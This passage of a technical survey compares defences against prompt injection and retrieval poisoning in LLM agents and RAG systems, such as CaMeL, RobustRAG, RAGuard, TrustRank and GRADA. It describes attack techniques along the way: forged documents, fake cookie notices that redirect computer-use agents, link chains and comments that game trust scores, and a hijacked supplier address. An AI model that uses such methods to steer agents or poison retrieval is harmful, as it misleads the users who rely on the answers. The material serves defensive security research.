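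Researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks, such as sending email and checking a calendar, with a fixed set of planted instructions. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. They also report that no attack within its threat model succeeded. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) makes the slightly weaker claim that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks.

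Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can make it look stronger than it is. Narisetty and colleagues point to twelve defences based on training, prompting or filtering, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When other researchers designed attacks against each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and more than 95% of the time against Spotlighting and Sandwich.

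Defences that control actions from outside the model have had fewer tests of this type. Narisetty and colleagues ran one on Progent, which checks every tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the test used one hand-written attack template and a small model with 7 billion parameters.

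### A fixed program with an open destination

For the pump question, CaMeL's planning model might write something like this:

```
manual   = search("P-200 servicing")
address  = read(manual, "address of the bulletin with the interval")
bulletin = fetch(address)
hours    = read(bulletin, "service interval in hours", type = number)
show(hours)
```

CaMeL separates the plan from the data, but in recursive retrieval the data determines part of the plan, namely where the system goes next. The engineer's question is enough to write every line of the plan, but the value of `address` has to come from the manual. A policy that refuses every address taken from a document prevents the system from reaching bulletin 14, while one that accepts them all lets anyone who can edit the manual decide where the system goes.

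The separation still stops a forged bulletin from making this program send an email or open a second page. The last reading step returns only a number, so it can't pass on an instruction either. The model that extracts the address receives only the manual and a short request, so it can't add the engineer's private fault report to the address. But the forged bulletin can still give the interval as 20,000 hours, and the program will show that figure to the engineer.

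The program also has to allow for the right number of hops. Suppose bulletin 14 contains only the line "Replaced by service note 22". The program above would find no interval and stop. To prevent this, the planning model could write a loop that follows up to three references until it finds an interval, but then each page in the chain would determine which page the program reads next.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this kind of influence "branch steering", in which untrusted data can select among a program's existing paths but can't add new ones. The paper extends CaMeL to agents that call other agents, and keeps untrusted text out of the instructions given to each agent's planning model. The limit on actions therefore holds however many agents are involved, but it doesn't establish which pages are reliable.

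A loop that searches for names instead of opening links would probably be vulnerable to the early steps of KidnapRAG. If the program asks the reading model what to search for next, a bait document can make the model return the invented person's quotation. The final step, an order to print a harmful phrase, would fail if the program accepted only a number. These conclusions are inferred from CaMeL's design, because Choi and colleagues did not test that defence.

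Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, showed that a web page can redirect a fixed program. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model can't see the screen, so it writes a branch for every situation it expects. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

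One of those branches handles cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues put a fake one in an advert, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They also describe versions of the attack that send the agent through harmless sites first, which gets around a check on where the link leads.

CaMeL's policies on data were left out for agents that click on a screen, because a policy without access to the screen's contents can't determine what a click at a given point will do. These policies are easier to apply to a document retriever, since a call such as `fetch(address)` includes the destination, which a policy can check.

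In this setting, the protected agent completed only 28% of the 109 tasks on the first attempt, all of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the protection. The paper highlights a figure of 57%, which counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. Token use rose by a factor of 1.9, compared with about 30 for FIDES, a related design that plans one step at a time while hiding what the tools return. Planning after every step suits recursive retrieval better because the system doesn't have to guess the number of hops, but each step sends the whole history to the planning model again.

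### Choosing a plan before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to restrict an agent. One removes the user's prompt from later steps and mainly protects against hostile users. The table applies the other five to the pump question.

| Pattern | What the system does | What a hostile page can still do |
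|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks a ready-made action, such as showing the manual, and never reads the result | Mislead the engineer, who has to read the manual and find bulletin 14 |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to one search, one fetch and an answer before it reads anything | Supply the address to fetch and change the answer |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a number, and the system combines the numbers | Contribute one false number |
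| Dual LLM | A planning model passes the address along as a variable without reading it | Change the value of the variable |
| Code-then-execute, as in CaMeL | The model writes a program, which can include loops and branches | Change values and select among the branches |

Map-reduce gives a hostile page the least influence, but only when the system already has the documents. Its restricted outputs, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer, can't supply the address of the next document. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an agent may struggle to commit to its actions in advance when each one depends on earlier results, as it does when a system follows references.

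All six patterns follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. A system can follow references without violating this principle only if opening a page cannot itself do harm. If the system reads only from a stored index, or if its origin checks and address rules work, the remaining danger is that it treats false content as true.

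### Answering from each passage separately

CaMeL cannot determine whether 2,000 hours or 20,000 is correct. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with RobustRAG, which limits how much any one passage can affect the answer.

RobustRAG runs the language model on the question once for each retrieved passage and then combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote. If one of ten passages is malicious and the answers from the other nine split six to three in favour of the right one, the malicious passage can only narrow the vote to six to four. In general, an attacker who controls k′ passages cannot change the result if the winning answer leads by more than k′ votes among the other passages.

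Written answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" give the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. The model then writes a final answer using only the common keywords, without seeing the passages again. Repeating a word in one answer doesn't raise its count, so one hostile passage can add at most one to the count of any word. Another version has the model read each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it gives each possible next token. A probability can't exceed one, so one hostile passage can add at most one to any token's total.

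Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on samples of up to 100 questions, using ten Google results for each. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the RealtimeQA question set, the keyword version answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one passage. Some of the other 62% were also hard to attack. Under two real attacks, accuracy stayed at 72%, and the attacks' success rates fell from 66% and 80% to 15% each. RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

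The guarantee weakens as the attacker controls more passages, and disappears when half are hostile. Newer work also tends to assume few hostile passages. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which combines sampled groups of three texts, retrieves eight texts by default and makes one of them hostile (20%, rounded down).

### Giving each seed one vote

Xiang and colleagues studied single searches and left questions that combine several passages to future work. The following account of how their bound would behave in recursive retrieval is based on reasoning, not experiments.

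A bound that assumes one hostile passage would fail with one hostile seed, because the seed's links bring in more hostile documents. In the earlier 65-document example, one hostile seed out of five accounts for 13 of the documents. If each document counts as one vote, the right answer is safe only when it leads by more than 13 votes among the 52 honest documents. Without a cap on links, the hostile seed would supply most of the documents and easily determine the result.

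Giving each seed one vote would restore a useful limit on an attacker's influence. The system would group each seed with everything reached from it, answer once from each group, and then combine the answers. A hostile seed would control only one vote, however many documents it brought in. With five seeds, one of them hostile, the attacker couldn't change the result if the four honest groups favoured the right answer by three to one.

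This defence works only if the groups are kept separate. An agent that keeps everything it reads in one memory could carry a planted instruction from one group into the next, so each group needs its own memory as well as its own page budget.

A hostile page can also enter several groups when honest pages link to it. One comment planted on a popular page, as in the tests by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, could then affect most of the votes. The system could assign each page only to the first group that reaches it, but the other groups would lose any useful evidence on that page.

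Grouping passages by seed suits the pump question better than answering from each passage separately. The answer requires both the manual and the bulletin, and because the system reaches one through the other, they stay in the same group and the model can read them together.

Questions that compare documents from different groups would be harder to answer. If the engineer asks whether the P-200 or the P-300 needs servicing more often, and the system reaches each service interval through a different manual, no group contains both intervals. Xiang and colleagues suggest dividing complex questions into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each, but dividing them would weaken the guarantee. If the system could guarantee 38% of the answers to simple questions, and the guarantees were independent, it could guarantee both parts of a two-part question only 14% of the time.

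No voting method can certify a fact that has only one source. If four of the five groups have nothing on the P-200's service interval and abstain, only one honest vote remains, and a single hostile group could produce a tie. Xiang and colleagues make the same point about single searches, where a guarantee is possible only when useful honest passages outnumber hostile ones.

### Removing one document at a time

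Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, look for documents that have an unusual effect on the answer. Their filter produces an answer from all the retrieved documents, then repeats this with each document left out in turn. It gives document i the score

A_i = (1 − s_i) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔH_i).

Here s_i is the similarity between the answers with and without the document, and ΔH_i is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the document is removed. The filter discards the document with the highest score.

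The filter reduced attack success to zero in every completed test on Natural Questions, with 5% to 30% of the samples poisoned. But these attacks were fairly weak. When 10% of the samples were poisoned, a retriever trained to rank planted passages lower held attack success to 7.2% even without the filter. Kumar and colleagues didn't test the stronger attack by Zou and colleagues, and they excluded planted instructions.

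Following references would probably cause two problems for this filter. If 13 hostile pages give the same false interval, removing one barely changes the answer, so none gets a high score. The filter could also discard the genuine bulletin, because removing the only document that gives the interval changes the answer completely, which makes 1 − s_i large. The score rises with any large change in the answer, although Kumar and colleagues expect the uncertainty term to distinguish a useful document from a planted one.

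Each additional document also requires another run of the model, so five documents require six runs and 65 would require 66. Leaving out one seed's whole group of documents at a time would need only six runs for five seeds and catch hostile pages that support one another if they all came from the same seed.

### Passing trust along links

Search engines faced a similar problem long before RAG. Spammers built link farms, groups of sites that linked to one another to raise their search rankings. In 2004, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen proposed TrustRank, which starts from a small set of pages that people have reviewed and passes trust along their links. It assumes that good pages rarely link to spam.

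TrustRank calculates the trust scores t from the equation

t = αMt + (1 − α)d,

where M divides each page's trust equally among the pages it links to, d assigns the starting trust to the reviewed pages, and α is a damping factor, often 0.85. Along a single path, each link passes on 0.85 divided by the number of links on the page. The table shows what remains of a starting trust of 1.

| Hops from a reviewed page | Three links per page | Ten links per page |
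|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.283 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.0006 |

A retriever could use these scores to decide when to stop. With three links per page and a minimum trust of 0.05, it would go at most two hops from the manual. The minimum would also limit the effect of a page with many links. If a page one hop from the manual had 20 links, each would pass on only 0.012, so the retriever would follow none of them. A link farm gets no trust until a trusted page links to it.

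An attacker can get around the minimum by using fewer links. Each hostile page with a single link passes on 85% of its trust, so a chain starting at 0.283 could continue for ten more hops before its trust score falls below 0.05. KidnapRAG used at most four chain-link documents, so a trust score that divides by the number of links would hardly hinder it.

An open comment section lets an attacker defeat the system more directly. Suppose a reviewed page has three links and a stranger adds a fourth in a comment. Each of the four linked pages, including the stranger's, now gets 0.2125 trust, more than twice the 0.080 that a genuine page two hops away would get. The stranger could instead add 97 links, which would cut the trust passed through each genuine link to 0.0085 and stop the retriever from following any of them.

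A retriever could treat a page's user comments as a separate, untrusted page. Many sites help with this by adding "nofollow" tags to links that users post. But no such tag exists for a comment that says "the interval is now in service note 22", which leads a system to search for the note instead of following a link.

### Comparing documents with one another

Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, use a calculation similar to TrustRank's but connect documents by similarity instead of links. They noticed that planted passages often resemble the question closely and the other retrieved documents only slightly. Their method gives the connection between documents i and j the weight

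w_ij = max(0, sim(i, j) − α[sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)]),

where q is the question and α here sets the size of the penalty for resembling it. Scores then spread along the connections with a damping factor of 0.85, so documents that resemble many others rise. The system retrieves ten documents and keeps the five with the highest scores.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with one planted document per question. The table shows how often the attack by Zou and colleagues succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

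| Method | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.7% | 46.5% |
| Similarity of embeddings | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| Similarity of wording | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| Similarity of wording, with the penalty | 3% | 8.5% |

When Zheng and colleagues used embeddings in their defence, the success rate of an attack that planted instructions fell from 98% to 2% on Natural Questions. Results were less consistent on HotpotQA, where questions need facts from several documents. Attack success there fell by more than 30% with the penalty, but by only about 10% without it. The researchers suggest that comparing single documents works less well when the answer is spread across several.

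For the same reason, GRADA could harm recursive retrieval even when nobody is attacking. The genuine bulletin has little in common with the other documents, so it could be ranked too low to be retrieved. A forged bulletin doesn't have to copy the question, so the penalty would hardly affect it. Hostile pages that link to one another could also use the same wording to raise each other's scores. Zheng and colleagues assume that planted documents are a minority, but without a cap on links, a hostile seed can bring in enough of them to make up the majority.

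ReliabilityRAG, another defence from 2025, identifies documents that contradict each other, then selects a large set with no contradictions, favouring documents that the search engine ranked highly. A page reached through a link has no search rank, so an operator would have to assign it one. If the page inherited the rank of the page that linked to it, a forged bulletin linked from a highly ranked manual would be favoured too.

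### Recording how the system reached a page

Several of these methods would work better if the system recorded the path to each document. For a distributor's page, the record might show that a search found an engineering forum, a user's post there linked to the page, and the system followed the link at 10:14. It would also include each page's address, the kind of reference, and who could write to the part of the page containing the reference.

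A policy may be unable to separate good references from bad ones if the labels don't record where each one came from. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension to CaMeL that checks a program before it runs. By default, the extension puts everything the reading model returns in the least trusted class, so the address of bulletin 14 would get the same label whether the model found it in the company's manual or in a stranger's comment. CaMeL's own labels record the source of each value, so a policy could accept addresses from the manual and refuse those from comments.

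A simple rule would be to trust a page no more than the least trusted document on the path to it. The distributor's page would then get the trust level of an anonymous post, even if the forum is reputable. This rule resembles the Biba model, a 1970s security model in which a program that reads low-integrity data drops to the level of that data. Narisetty and colleagues apply the model to agents.

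If the system found the same page through a more trusted path, it could use that path instead. For example, an engineer might first see bulletin 14 mentioned on the forum, but the system could later reach it from the manual.

Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed version of FIDES treats unlabelled values as trusted. Treating unlabelled documents from the open web as untrusted is safer. A stranger's text also gets the same trust level as the user's own words if the user pastes it into a question.

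A path record doesn't stop an attack unless a rule uses it. But if an operator later discovers that a page was hostile, the record shows which other pages it led to and which answers relied on them. There is little research on this. Xu and colleagues list four defence papers that focus on the document store, including D-RAG, which applies provenance controls to it.

### What each defence stops and costs

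The costs in the table come from different tests, so they can't rank the defences.

| Defence | What it limits | Cost | Tested with several steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Actions that the user's request didn't call for | 77% of tasks completed, against 84% without it | Yes, on tasks averaging about five tool calls |
| CaMeL for computer use | The same, but pages can still redirect it | 28% of previously completed tasks on one attempt, 57% on five | Yes, on computer tasks, including web browsing |
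| RobustRAG | The influence of a few hostile passages | Little lost accuracy on short answers, up to 3.65 times slower | No |
| RAGuard | A single false document with a large effect | Six runs of the model for five documents | No |
| GRADA | Planted text that resembles the question more than the other documents | May drop useful documents that resemble few others | No, although HotpotQA needs several documents |
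| TrustRank | Pages far from any reviewed page | Loses genuine pages that are also far away | It follows links, but its purpose was ranking web pages |
| One vote per seed | The number of votes one hostile seed can win | Can't combine evidence from different seeds | No |
| Path records | Nothing without a rule that uses them | Storage, and labels that somebody has to maintain | No |

Results from a single search may not carry over, as RAGDefender's mixed record against KidnapRAG suggests.

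Even a combination of these defences could miss the attack on the supplier's lapsed web address. The program would make only the expected requests, the manual and the forged bulletin would count as one vote between them, and the path would run through a document that the company had checked. A stored copy of the original bulletin would show the change from 2,000 hours to 20,000, but the supplier might have had a good reason to change the interval. Somebody would have to check the new figure with the supplier or against a source that doesn't depend on that address.
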